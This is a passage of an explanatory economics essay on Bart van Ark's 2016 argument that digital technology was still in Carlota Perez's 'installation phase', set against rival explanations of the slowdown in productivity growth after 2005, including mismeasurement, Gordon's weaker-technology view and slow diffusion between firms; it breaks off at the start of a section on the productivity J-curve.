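# Bart van Ark's 2016 argument on the productivity paradox of the new digital economy

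## Slow productivity growth in an age of digital technology

In *The Productivity Paradox of the New Digital Economy* (2016), the Dutch economist Bart van Ark asked why productivity growth had stayed weak while businesses spent heavily on digital technology. He argued that the technology was still in an "installation phase", and that gains across the whole economy might come only in a later "deployment phase", when it was in general use. He took both terms from Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions.

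The "New Digital Economy" is van Ark's name for the combination of mobile technology, internet access almost everywhere and cloud computing, which lets firms rent storage and software over the internet instead of owning the machines. He dates it from about 2007.

Van Ark came to the subject as a specialist in measurement. He earned his doctorate at the University of Groningen in 1993 with a comparison of manufacturing productivity in ten countries. According to his *Short Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he later led EU KLEMS, a project that compared productivity across the European Union by industry. From 2008 to 2020 he was chief economist of The Conference Board, a business membership and research association in New York. He was managing director of The Productivity Institute, a UK-wide research organisation, from 2020 to 2026 and is now a senior fellow there, according to the institute's *Professor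 Bart van Ark*.

Van Ark published the argument twice in 2016. *Navigating the New Digital Economy*, released in May, is a report for business readers, written with Abdul Erumban, Carol Corrado and Gad Levanon. The Conference Board's announcement, *Digitized, Not Monetized* (2016), says the report combines economy-wide, industry and company data with interviews with executives at a dozen large companies. The report also advises firms on getting returns from their digital spending sooner. In the autumn, van Ark alone published an article in the *International Productivity Monitor*, whose advisory board he was then on, reviewing the evidence for the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. His own list, *Publications* (2025), does not mark the article with the asterisk he gives to peer-reviewed work. Passages from the article quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2017) show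 that it reuses the report's main industry figures, so the two texts are not independent evidence.

### Output per hour and where it comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. If an economy's output grows by 3 per cent in a year and its hours of work by 2 per cent, labour productivity has grown by about 1 per cent.

Workers can produce more in an hour because they have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because firms get more out of the same equipment and skills. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to capture the last of these. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, or, in the short gloss van Ark gave in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the efficiency with which an economy uses the two together. Economists split labour productivity growth among these sources with an identity that they call growth accounting:

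labour productivity growth = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of labour quality + TFP growth

In symbols,

$$\Delta \ln \frac{Y}{H} = s_K \, \Delta \ln \frac{K}{H} + s_L \, \Delta \ln Q + \Delta \ln A$$

*Y* is output, *H* is hours worked, *K* is the services of capital, *Q* is the average quality of labour (its mix of skills and experience) and *A* is TFP. The weights *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the shares of capital and labour in total costs and add up to one. Δln stands for a growth rate.

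Suppose output per hour grows by 2 per cent, capital per hour by 3 per cent and labour quality by 0.3 per cent. With a weight of one third on capital and two thirds on labour quality, capital contributes 1.0 percentage point to growth in output per hour and labour quality contributes 0.2. The remaining 0.8 percentage points are TFP growth.

Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so in that last step they subtract everything they can measure and call the remainder TFP. A new invention can raise it, but so can a better-run warehouse, and an error in the price statistics will also change it. A fall in TFP growth therefore doesn't by itself show that technology has stopped advancing.

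In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) cites estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for the United States between 1987 and 1993. Stocks of computer hardware and software were growing by about 17 and 15 per cent a year, but the income attributable to them was only about 0.9 and 0.7 per cent of output. Weighted by these shares, they together added only some 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth. Sichel argued that the expected gains from computers were missing because there was not yet enough computer capital to matter. David accepted the arithmetic but thought the harder part of the puzzle remained, since a small stock of computers could not explain why TFP growth had collapsed.

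### From Solow's remark to the slowdown after 2005

The puzzle Sichel was trying to solve dates from the summer of 1987, when Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists quickly took up the line, and for years the statistics supported it. By David's account, labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by only 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996, 2.25 percentage points below its pace between 1950 and 1972. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by just 0.11 per cent a year.

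Growth in output per hour in the same part of the economy then picked up, from 1.1 per cent in 1995 to 3.1 per cent in 1998 and 4.3 per cent in 2002. It averaged 3.3 per cent a year from 1998 to 2005. In January 2000 David described even the optimists among his academic colleagues as still waiting to see whether the faster growth was only an effect of the business cycle. Growth did not accelerate similarly in other rich countries.

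By 2006 the revival was over. American output per hour grew by 1.1 per cent that year and, apart from two strong years in 2009 and 2010, growth did not recover. It averaged 0.8 per cent from 2010 to 2018. In growth-accounting terms, capital per hour contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1997 and 2005, labour quality 0.2 and TFP 1.7. Between 2005 and 2018 the contributions were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. About two thirds of the slowdown therefore came from lower TFP growth, and nearly all the rest from slower growth in capital per hour. The capital slowdown is a little hard to reconcile with any account that starts from heavy business spending. Firms were spending freely on digital technology, but their investment as a whole was adding less to growth in output per hour than before.

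A later paper, *Productivity & Innovation Competencies in the Midst of the Digital Transformation Age* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2019), gives the clearest comparison of the three countries in van Ark's article. It measures gross domestic product per hour for the whole economy, including government and farming, so its American figures are lower than those for business alone. It compares the eleven years before 2007 with the eleven years that followed, then repeats the comparison without 2008 to 2012, the years of the financial crisis and its aftermath.

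| Growth of output per hour, per cent a year | 1996–2006 | 2007–2017 | 2003–2007 | 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.06 | 0.96 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| United Kingdom | 1.73 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Germany | 1.47 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 0.96 |

A difference of a percentage point in annual productivity growth compounds quickly. Output per hour would rise by about 23 per cent in ten years at the earlier American rate, but by about 10 per cent at the later one. In the United Kingdom, it would rise by 19 per cent at the earlier rate and by a little over 2 per cent at the later one.

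The crisis explains some of the slowdown, and much more of it in Britain than elsewhere. Excluding the crisis years reduces the British slowdown from 1.50 percentage points to 0.41, barely changes the German one, and slightly increases the American one. The recession and slow recovery can't fully explain the American slowdown, because growth there was weaker from 2013 to 2017 than over the full period that includes the recession.

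The choice of 2007 as the dividing year also deserves some caution. It fits van Ark's dating of the New Digital Economy, but van Ark and colleagues put the start of the American slowdown at around 2005, and they attribute Europe's two extra good years mostly to the business cycle, especially in Germany. American productivity growth was already falling before smartphones and cloud services had spread, so the new technology did not start the decline.

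### Why gains from a general purpose technology can lag

Van Ark's reason for expecting a delay rests on the idea of a general purpose technology, which spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity and computing have done. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out those three features in the 1990s. The further inventions take time. A firm can buy a better machine of a familiar kind and use it the same week, but much of the value of a general purpose technology lies in products and working methods that nobody has devised when the technology first goes on sale.

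David argued from 1989 onwards that this explained Solow's remark, and he drew a parallel with the electrification of factories. Businesses began using dynamos to generate electricity in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, but American industry reached the final stages of electrification only in the second quarter of the twentieth.

The long wait was due to how factories worked. A steam-powered factory typically ran on one large engine, which turned all the machines through a system of overhead shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts saved little besides some fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work, and the building no longer had to be strong enough to carry the shafting. But this required new layouts, often new buildings, and people who knew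 how to run them, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had good reason to put off the expense.

David concluded from cases like this one that a new general purpose technology needs new plant, skills and forms of organisation, and often new laws and regulations, which usually take decades to put in place. Meanwhile, some of the effort goes into approaches that fail, old equipment loses value, and much of the new investment is closer to experiment than to routine production. He thought enthusiasts tended to be long-sighted, seeing the distant future clearly but the obstacles just ahead poorly, and he gave the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century as an example.

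In growth accounting, such a transition should show up as weak TFP growth, even if every firm is spending its money sensibly. New computers count as capital as soon as a firm uses them, and the hours its staff spend reorganising the work count as labour, but the extra output arrives later, perhaps years later. Until then, inputs rise faster than output, which lowers measured TFP growth. The American figures after 2005 broadly fit this pattern.

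Slow productivity growth would also appear if the technology were a disappointment, which is the main difficulty with arguing from electricity. David reports an objection of this sort from Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, who granted in 1997 that information technology might raise TFP growth in the long run but thought the long run too vague to be useful to anyone managing an economy. Almost no run of poor figures would disprove a forecast of gains within "decades, rather than years". David held that the gains depended on firms and governments completing the many complementary changes, and that no market mechanism guaranteed this. The analogy makes a delay plausible, but showing that a particular technology is in one requires evidence that the complementary changes are under way and unfinished.

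Van Ark and colleagues decided that mobile devices, cloud computing and artificial intelligence did not amount to a new general purpose technology. They treat the whole era of information and communication technology (ICT) as a single general purpose technology, because the growth of computing power drives all of it. They use 2007 only to separate the "Old Digital Economy" of the personal computer and the early internet from the new one.

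The parallel with electricity is inexact. In David's account, electricity raised factory productivity after a long delay. Digital technology had already raised productivity growth in the United States between about 1995 and 2005, before growth fell back, so van Ark has to assume a second delay within the life of the same technology. A delay alone would explain why growth failed to rise after 2007, but not why it fell as far as it did. For that, either the gains from the personal computer and the early internet were running out, or the move to the newer technology was itself costly, or something unrelated to technology was lowering productivity. In 2019, van Ark and his colleagues said that their earlier work had attributed the slowdown among the heaviest users of digital technology partly to the usual lag of a general purpose technology and partly to the difficulty of digital transformation,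 which means reorganising a business around its technology and data.

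## Van Ark's case that digital technology was still being installed

Van Ark thought that firms had bought the new technology but had not yet reorganised to use it well. He drew on a theory from Perez's 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, to explain why reorganising might take years.

### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s and dates each from a single breakthrough, such as Richard Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771 or the Intel microprocessor in 1971. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, defines a revolution as a cluster of technologies that depend on one another and can transform the rest of the economy. A revolution usually centres on an input that is cheap, getting cheaper and useful almost everywhere. That input was coal in the age of railways and oil in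 the age of the car, and today it is microchips.

Before a cheap input can transform other industries, managers, engineers, investors and customers have to work out the best way to use it. Perez calls the shared understanding they eventually reach a "techno-economic paradigm". They reach it by trial and error, and have to unlearn methods that made them successful before. She therefore expects the effect on the economy to be "localized and minor" at first and to become widespread only with time.

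Perez (2012) argues in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* that this learning takes place in two periods, each lasting two or three decades. Finance leads the installation period. Investors back rival experiments, many of which fail, and pay for new infrastructure. Some industries and regions grow explosively while others stagnate. In the deployment period, established producers take the lead, with help from government, and the gains spread to the rest of the economy.

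A financial crash separates the two periods. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009), Perez explains how success in the installation period leads to the crash. After years of experiment, engineers know what they can build, and a few huge fortunes convince investors that high profits carry little risk. Soon investors have more money than there are projects to fund, and share prices no longer reflect profits. At the peak of Britain's railway mania in 1847, railways absorbed about 7 per cent of national income and nearly 55 per cent of all fixed investment.

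The crash ends the dominance of finance, but the new infrastructure and methods survive it. Perez argues that deployment can't follow until governments regulate finance and give innovation a direction, and she calls the interval before they succeed the "turning point". In her chronology, it lasted two years after the railway panic, but in the United States it lasted from 1929 to 1943.

| Start | Technologies | Crash | Deployment |
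|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry and canals | 1793 | Great British Leap |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel and heavy engineering | 1890–93 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | 1929 | Boom after the Second World War |
| 1971 | ICT | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still to come when Perez wrote in 2009 |

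Van Ark applied this history to productivity. He and his colleagues later wrote that during installation, firms' new spending on machinery, innovation and reorganisation exceeds the recovery in output. New businesses appear faster than old ones close, so unproductive firms survive. Survival was easier in the 2010s, when credit was cheap and wages grew slowly. During deployment, competition drives out the weaker firms, and their workers and capital move to better ones.

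Perez herself is more cautious about national statistics. She rejects the older idea of "long waves" in economic growth and warns that the patterns she describes "cannot be reduced to behaviours of aggregate economic variables". Her theory implies that gains will be uneven before they are general, but not that productivity will grow at any particular rate in either period, so van Ark had to support that step with data.

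### Evidence that the transition was unfinished

Digital technology was still getting cheaper when van Ark wrote. The Conference Board reported that the relative price of ICT assets had fallen by almost 10 per cent overall, and that the prices of ICT services were falling by as much as 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same budget would buy about 43 per cent more services after a year. The Conference Board also calculated that official figures understated productivity growth in American business by about 0.3 percentage points a year, largely because of these price falls.

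Firms were also changing how they paid for the technology. In the United States, spending on ICT services such as cloud computing had risen to about two thirds of investment in hardware and software. In Germany and the United Kingdom, it had overtaken such investment.

This shift helps to explain how firms could spend heavily on digital technology while capital per hour grew slowly. A firm that rents computing power has a running cost instead of an investment. But this is only part of the explanation, because the rented servers still count as capital for the company that owns them. According to The Conference Board's *Navigating the Digital Economy*, a companion report for senior executives, renting gives firms more flexibility, but only agile businesses can take advantage of it.

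Van Ark also found a continued increase in the "knowledge-based assets" that support ICT. These assets, which economists more often call intangible assets, include product design, staff training and organisational improvements. They resemble the complementary changes that David thought electrification had required. Their growth suggests that firms were trying to adapt, though it can't show how much they still had to change.

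One of the obstacles seems to have been a shortage of people who could interpret data. Conference Board figures showed major shortages of data scientists and research analysts, but the labour market for programmers and software developers was about as tight as for workers in general.

Van Ark's evidence on adoption, which Conversable Economist quotes, came from a survey of more than 550 companies about "big data" analytics. In 2015, 28 per cent of the North American companies and 16 per cent of the European ones had made big-data projects part of their regular business. Another 25 per cent in North America and 23 per cent in Europe were running pilots. That leaves 47 per cent in North America and 61 per cent in Europe with no project. Among retailers, 27 per cent used such projects regularly, compared with 13 per cent of manufacturers.

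One would expect figures like these early in the spread of a technology. However, they cover only one use of digital services, and some of the firms without a project may have decided, perhaps correctly, that one wouldn't be worth the cost. The survey is better evidence for van Ark's claim that adoption was incomplete than for his expectation that further adoption would raise productivity.

### The slowdown among the heaviest users

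Van Ark found that the industries that had adopted the most technology had slowed down the most. If slow adoption were the whole problem, those industries should have been pulling ahead.

Van Ark and his co-authors ranked industries by their purchases of ICT assets and services. They treated digital-producing industries, such as telecommunications and IT services, as a separate group. The heavier users included trade, finance, professional services and public administration, but also chemicals, oil refining and transport equipment manufacturing.

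The more digital-intensive half of industries accounted for 60 per cent of the slowdown in labour productivity growth after 2007 in the United States, 66 per cent in Germany and 54 per cent in the United Kingdom. In the United States, these industries' share of total productivity growth fell from 46 to 26 per cent.

Van Ark took these figures as a sign that firms were finding the technology hard to absorb. He and his colleagues later distinguished digital transformation from "digitisation", the adoption of digital tools. A retailer that opens an online shop has digitised some of its sales. To transform the business, it might have to connect its stock, suppliers, staff and customer records, and then change who makes which decisions. During the change, a firm may have to pay for old and new systems at once, lose sales from its existing business to its new one, and use up its managers' time.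 The heaviest users would face most of these difficulties, which could explain why they gained the least from their spending.

Van Ark also argued that weak economic growth slowed the spread of the technology. This is plausible, since a firm with flat sales has less reason to rebuild its operations. But it makes the argument partly circular, because weak growth delays adoption and delayed adoption keeps growth weak. This does not explain what started the slowdown.

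The industry figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the growth spurt of 1995 to 2004 was a one-time blip. The economist Brad DeLong described it that way in a talk in September 2016, though he and others had hoped it was permanent (DeLong 2016, *Brookings Productivity Festival*). If he was right, the industries that gained most from personal computers and the early internet could be expected to slow the most when those gains ran out. Van Ark's own earlier work shows how much the boom owed to digital technology. *Productivity and Digitalisation in Europe* attributed about 24 per cent of American economic growth between 1995 and 2007 to ICT capital alone, against 18 per cent in the European Union.

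The American percentages allow a rough check. Before the slowdown, the heavy users supplied 46 per cent of productivity growth. If every industry's contribution had shrunk in the same proportion, they would have accounted for 46 per cent of the slowdown as well. The actual figure was 60 per cent, so their decline was steeper than average. To see by how much, let *r* be productivity growth in the later period as a fraction of growth in the earlier one. If all three percentages cover the same two periods, then

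$$0.46 - 0.26\,r = 0.60\,(1 - r)$$

which gives *r* ≈ 0.41. The heavy users' contribution therefore fell by roughly three quarters, and that of all other industries by a little over two fifths.

Heavy users of digital technology had contributed the most before, which explains a good part of the finding but not all of it. The rest is consistent with both van Ark and DeLong, because either the end of a boom concentrated among heavy users or a costly reorganisation would leave them with an unusually steep fall.

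Productivity growth in these industries before 1995 would be a better baseline. If the boom had simply ended, growth should have returned to about its earlier rate, whereas a costly transition should have pushed it below that rate. For American business as a whole, growth in the 2010s did return to about its rate of the late 1980s and early 1990s. This slightly favours DeLong's explanation, though the comparison is rough because statisticians have revised their data since David reported the earlier rate.

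The German evidence for van Ark's case is fragile. Germany had no digital boom comparable with the American one, yet in the earlier figures its heavy users accounted for the largest share of the slowdown. Van Ark and colleagues' 2019 figures, which use later data and a somewhat different grouping of industries, imply that heavy users accounted for under 30 per cent of the slowdown in Germany, about 40 per cent in Britain and about 80 per cent in the United States. The finding is therefore robust only for the United States, where the end of a boom is also the most natural explanation.

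### How long installation was supposed to last

Van Ark concluded in 2016 that the New Digital Economy was producing only "random and localized gains", and he did not expect large effects on economy-wide growth "any time soon". He also warned that the move from installation to deployment might not be smooth. Firms might overspend, and a crisis might then temporarily cut both their spending and their returns before the technology delivered lasting gains.

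A few years of data are enough to test a forecast that large gains won't come soon, but the expectation that they will come later is harder to test because it depends on when installation ends. Perez's history might have provided a date for the end of installation, but her chronology doesn't match van Ark's.

She dates the ICT revolution from 1971. Her 2009 paper on the double bubble treats the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as two stages of one collapse, equivalent to the crash of 1929. In a chart in her 2012 article, the label "We are here" marks a turning point that began in 2007. On those dates, installation was over by the time van Ark's New Digital Economy began, and the crisis he thought might lie ahead had already happened.

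Perez has been less definite since. In April 2017, a few months after van Ark's article appeared, Perez (2017) wrote in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* that the ICT revolution had yet to emerge from its turning point. A 2022 essay that she lists in *Articles and Blogs* attributes the long ICT "installation period" mainly to China and a global financial system detached from production. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who met her when she lectured at IBM in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recalls that she always answered that the necessary financial corrections had not taken place, even after the two crashes. That answer is hard to reconcile with her 2009 account, in which the two crashes together were the equivalent of 1929.

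*The Deployment Age* (2015), a conference talk published by Reaction Wheel, also used Perez's theory but described the transition to deployment as already under way. It proposed the next ten years as a test of the theory. Van Ark placed the economy still in installation, and Perez placed it at the turning point between the two periods. These three assessments, made between October 2015 and April 2017, could differ this much because the theory has no agreed measure of when one period gives way to the next.

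Perez and van Ark agreed that the broad gains had not yet arrived, but when to expect them depends heavily on when the revolution began. If it began in 1971, installation should have ended by about 2001, or a few years later at most. Perez also estimates that a revolution takes fifty to sixty years to deploy fully and exhaust its potential, which would mean exhaustion between 2021 and 2031. If the main gains were still some way off in 2016, there would be very little time left for them. On her dates, installation also can't explain the weak productivity growth, because American growth accelerated after 1995, during installation, and was weak after the crash.

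Van Ark's argument would be stronger if installation began in 2007, because it would then last until some time between 2027 and 2037, and weak growth in 2016 would be no surprise. But van Ark counts the whole ICT era as a single general purpose technology, and Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, regards even artificial intelligence as a development within the ICT revolution.

Perez allows for large leaps within a revolution, such as the one that followed the opening of the internet to private business in the 1990s. Mobile and cloud technology could be another, with its own adjustment costs and delay. But her two periods describe a whole revolution and give no timetable for a leap within one. Van Ark's forecast of eventual gains therefore has to rest on his evidence about firms. In 2016 that evidence showed that many firms had not finished adapting, but it did not show that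 they would be much more productive once they had.

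## Three rival explanations of the slowdown

Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, brought van Ark's article to a wider readership in February 2017, highlighting its most counterintuitive finding, that the industries using the most digital technology had led the slowdown. Economists at the European Central Bank, the Bundesbank, the Banque de France and the World Bank have since cited van Ark, often in work on digital technology and productivity. In *Digitalization*, a Bank of Canada survey, Mollins and Taskin (2023) use the article to represent the view that the gains from digital technology are delayed. They contrast this with Robert Gordon's view that innovation has weakened and John Fernald's view that growth has merely returned to normal after an exceptional decade.

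### Faulty measurement

Productivity may have slowed less than the statistics show. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Prices and ICT Services*, attribute this view to Hal Varian of Google, and some academic economists supported it too.

Statisticians convert sales into real output by dividing by a price index, which has to allow for improvements in quality. Suppose firms spend $1 million on servers in each of two years, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 20 per cent. They get 25 per cent more computing power in the second year. If the official price index falls by only 10 per cent, the figures will show real purchases rising by 11 per cent.

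Derviş and Qureshi (2016) explain in *The Productivity Slump* that gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out most of the benefit people get from services such as Google search and Facebook, because people pay nothing to use them.

Van Ark agreed that official figures understated digital output, but the error that The Conference Board estimated, about 0.3 percentage points a year, is small beside the American slowdown of 1.1 points after 2007. Even if the error had been zero before 2007, it would explain only

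$$\frac{0.3}{1.1} \approx 27\%$$

of the slowdown. The comparison is also a little generous, because the 0.3 points apply to business alone and the 1.1 points include government. For business alone, Derviş and Qureshi give a fall from 3.2 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4 per cent in 2004–14. Against that slowdown of 1.8 points, 0.3 is about a sixth.

In practice the error was not zero before the slowdown, and an error that stays the same size lowers growth equally in both periods. Only a change in the error matters:

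true slowdown = measured slowdown − (later error − earlier error)

If official figures had already understated growth by 0.2 points before 2007, correcting them would reduce the slowdown by 0.1 points, less than a tenth of the total.

Byrne and Corrado built new price indexes for equipment and software and compared them with the official ones. Between 2004 and 2014, server prices fell by 10.7 per cent a year in the official index and by 26.1 per cent in theirs. For computer storage, the figures were 4.7 and 26.1 per cent. Corrado also co-wrote the Conference Board report, so these results are not an independent check on it.

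Prices for cloud services offered a check on these results. A cloud provider in effect rents out its equipment, so rental prices and equipment prices should fall at similar rates unless the provider also gets more use out of each machine. Press reports implied that cloud prices were falling by about 30 per cent a year. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2011 that running a basic internet application had cost about $150,000 a month in 2000 and now cost about $1,500. It's hard to see how rental prices could fall that fast if equipment prices were falling as slowly as the official indexes implied.

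For ICT investment as a whole, Byrne and Corrado found that official figures understated the annual fall in prices by 4.8 percentage points in 1994–2004 and by 5.8 points in 2004–14. Correcting the later figures would add about 0.22 points a year to growth in output per hour. But if firms bought more computing power than the statistics show, they also had more capital to work with, so the correction would also raise the contribution of ICT capital to that growth by 0.4 to 0.6 points a year. Because this exceeds the added output growth, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points lower.

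According to Derviş and Qureshi, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that the growing error in ICT prices did not explain any of the slowdown. The United States had come to import more of its ICT equipment and make less of it. When an American firm buys an imported server, an error in the price affects recorded investment and recorded imports equally, so GDP does not change. Correcting the errors therefore raises growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, which makes the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger.

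Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also estimated that counting the full consumer benefit of free internet services, valued by the time people spend online, would add only about 0.3 per cent a year to GDP. Productivity slowed at least as much in manufacturing, trade and utilities, where output is relatively easy to measure, as in the services where it is hard to measure.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson (2016) examined whether unrecorded output could explain the slowdown. By late 2015, annual US output was about $2.7 trillion lower than it would have been on the earlier trend. ICT industries made up less than 8 per cent of the economy in 2004. To produce the missing output, their labour productivity would have had to rise by 363 per cent over eleven years, or about 15 per cent a year. The largest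 estimate of the value of free internet services was less than a third of the gap. If uncounted ICT output were the cause, productivity growth should have slowed more in countries that made or used more ICT, but it had not.

Syverson's remaining test compared a country's total income with its total output. The two are equal in principle, but wages paid for making free products might appear as income with no matching measured output. Measured income had exceeded measured output since 2004, but the gap first appeared before the slowdown and came from unusually high income from capital, not from wages.

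These tests leave some room for doubt. Ahmad and Schreyer (2016), in *Are GDP and Productivity Measures Up to the Challenges*, judged the accounting framework of GDP broadly adequate for a digital economy but found many practical problems, especially with prices. Derviş and Qureshi add that most research had focused on the ICT industries, so it could have missed improvements that digital technology brought to health care or education.

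Still, the main conclusion has held up. In Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2017), Syverson listed four studies, including his own, that used different methods and data and found the slowdown mostly real. Mollins and Taskin concluded in 2023 that mismeasurement played a small role, "if any at all". In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, Syverson continues to treat the slowdown as a fact. He is now concerned with measuring the work firms put into reorganising themselves, a problem that price indexes don't address.

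### Weaker technology

Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the slowdown is real and that digital technology is less powerful than earlier inventions. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, Gordon (2016) compares digital technology with the changes between 1870 and 1970, when American families gained electric light and much longer, healthier lives. He doubts that any later technology will match them.

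The journal issue containing van Ark's article also included an exchange between Daniel Sichel and Gordon about Gordon's book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Sichel's estimates from the 1990s had shown how little computer capital American firms then owned. In his review, *Two Books for the Price of One*, Sichel (2016) praised Gordon's history but found his forecast "more speculative and controversial", and saw plenty of room for optimism. Gordon (2016), in *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article*, emphasised that TFP had grown only about a third as fast since 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. The digital revolution had raised growth from 1995 to 2004, but he took the slow growth since then as a sign that its major effects were "largely over".

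Gordon's argument depends on the difference between a higher level of productivity and faster growth. Suppose a warehouse replaces paper records with an electronic inventory and can then handle 10 per cent more goods with the same staff. If the change takes five years, productivity grows by about 2 per cent a year. Then the growth stops, but the warehouse keeps the improvement. If most firms make the change in the same decade, national productivity growth will rise and then fall. Fernald described the effect of ICT this way in 2015.

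Gordon and Sayed (2020) tested this account in *Transatlantic Technologies* with industry data for the United States and ten western European countries. Industries that used or produced a lot of ICT drove almost all of the American revival after 1995. The gains came mostly from services and from the manufacture of computer hardware. Europe invested less in ICT and got little benefit from it even in industries that used it heavily.

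| Growth of output per hour, per cent a year | 1977–1995 | 1995–2005 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole economy | 1.11 | 2.17 | 0.87 |
| United States, market services | 1.41 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| Ten European countries, whole economy | 2.21 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Ten European countries, market services | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.63 |

The rise and fall in American growth is what one would expect from a one-time gain, but in market services, where many of the heavy ICT users are, growth fell to less than half its rate before 1995. The end of a boom can't by itself explain a fall below the earlier rate. Productivity lost during van Ark's transition could, and so could the financial crisis, which falls in the middle of the last period. The end of a boom also can't explain Europe's slowdown after 2005, because Europe had not had a boom. Gordon and Sayed see a broader decline in how much innovation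 adds to productivity, which would explain both slowdowns but goes well beyond what their ICT results establish.

Falling prices are the main evidence that digital technology itself had not stalled. Byrne and Corrado used their corrected prices to estimate how much ICT could add to American labour productivity growth if recent trends continued. Their estimate has one part for the use of ICT and one for its production:

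$$0.113 \times 9.9 + 0.056 \times 5.75 \approx 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4$$

The first part of the estimate multiplies payments for ICT capital and purchased ICT services, which equal 11.3 per cent of payments to labour, by the 9.9 per cent a year at which ICT assets were getting cheaper relative to other goods. The second part multiplies ICT's 5.6 per cent share of final output by the faster productivity growth of American ICT producers, 5.75 points a year. The two parts add up to 1.4 percentage points a year, about a quarter of which comes from the spread of cloud and related services.

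This supports van Ark's belief that large gains were possible, but it is an estimate of potential. Output per hour in the American economy grew by only about half a per cent a year from 2010 to 2015. If ICT was already contributing 1.4 points, everything else must have been reducing growth by almost a full point, which is hard to believe. More likely, firms were not yet getting the benefit, or cheaper computing is worth less to them than the calculation assumes. For example, a firm whose staff mostly write letters and answer the telephone doesn't become twice as productive when its computers double in speed.

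Van Ark and Gordon both expected productivity to grow slowly in the years just after 2016, so slow growth in those years would not be evidence for either over the other. After that, Gordon would expect growth to stay slow, with technical change that was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Van Ark would expect growth to rise and stay higher, with heavy users of digital technology recovering first and other industries gaining later. A long revival would be strong evidence against Gordon. Continued slow growth would weaken van Ark's case only gradually, since he gave no date for the gains. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson later bet against Gordon on the direction of productivity growth.

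### Slow spread between firms

Technology can advance quickly at a few firms while average productivity barely grows. In 2016 Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal reported a widening gap between the most productive firms and the rest, using data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Mollins and Taskin cite this work as evidence that digital technology widens the gap and ultimately lowers productivity growth across the economy.

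A hypothetical example shows how this affects the average. Suppose the leaders produce a tenth of an industry's output and their productivity grows by 4 per cent a year, while that of the other firms grows by 0.5 per cent. The industry's productivity then grows by only about 0.85 per cent a year (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5). After ten years the leaders are 48 per cent more productive and the others 5 per cent.

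On this view, the fault lies in what Derviş and Qureshi call the "diffusion machine", not in innovation. They list possible causes, including a lack of the right skills, weak competition, obstacles to investment and a fall in the number of new firms.

Van Ark and colleagues treat the gap as a normal part of the delay. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "mushroom" growth, which springs up in a few places, and "yeasty" growth, which raises the whole economy. In their account, digital technology was producing mushroom growth during installation and would produce yeasty growth during deployment. But they studied industries, not individual firms, so they did not test whether the laggards were starting to catch up.

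Whether the gap competes with van Ark's explanation depends on why the laggards are behind. If they need more time to learn, the gap is the mechanism behind his explanation and should narrow as the technology matures. If the leaders' advantage itself keeps other firms from catching up, the gap is a rival explanation, because most firms would not benefit even from fully mature technology. Mollins and Taskin describe the second possibility as a "winner-takes-all" market and link recent waves of digital technology partly to rising market power and to larger benefits for big firms.

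Skills and management seem to matter more than the price of the technology, which is probably not what holds most laggards back. Small firms can now rent computing power that only large firms could once have owned, so cheaper cloud services should have narrowed the gap. Mollins and Taskin cite Prasanna Tambe's finding that investment in big-data software paid off only in industries with suitably skilled workers. Gordon and Sayed discuss a 2012 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that American-owned multinationals operating in Europe gained from ICT while European firms did not. Both groups worked in the same countries and had access to the same technology, which suggests that their managers used it differently.

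This evidence fits van Ark's account, because firms can acquire skills and learn better management. It also shows that learning may take a very long time. Gordon and Sayed recall that in 2007 Robert Inklaar and colleagues expected more ICT investment and a revival of growth in Europe over the next few years, but the revival never came. Van Ark had good reason to expect some firms to catch up, but Europe's experience with the previous generation of digital technology gave little assurance that most would.

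### The productivity J-curve

Van Ark treats mismeasurement and delay as separate problems. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson combined the two in what they called the productivity J-curve. When a firm reorganises around a new technology, it creates intangible assets. National accounts record the wages paid for this work but usually not the assets.

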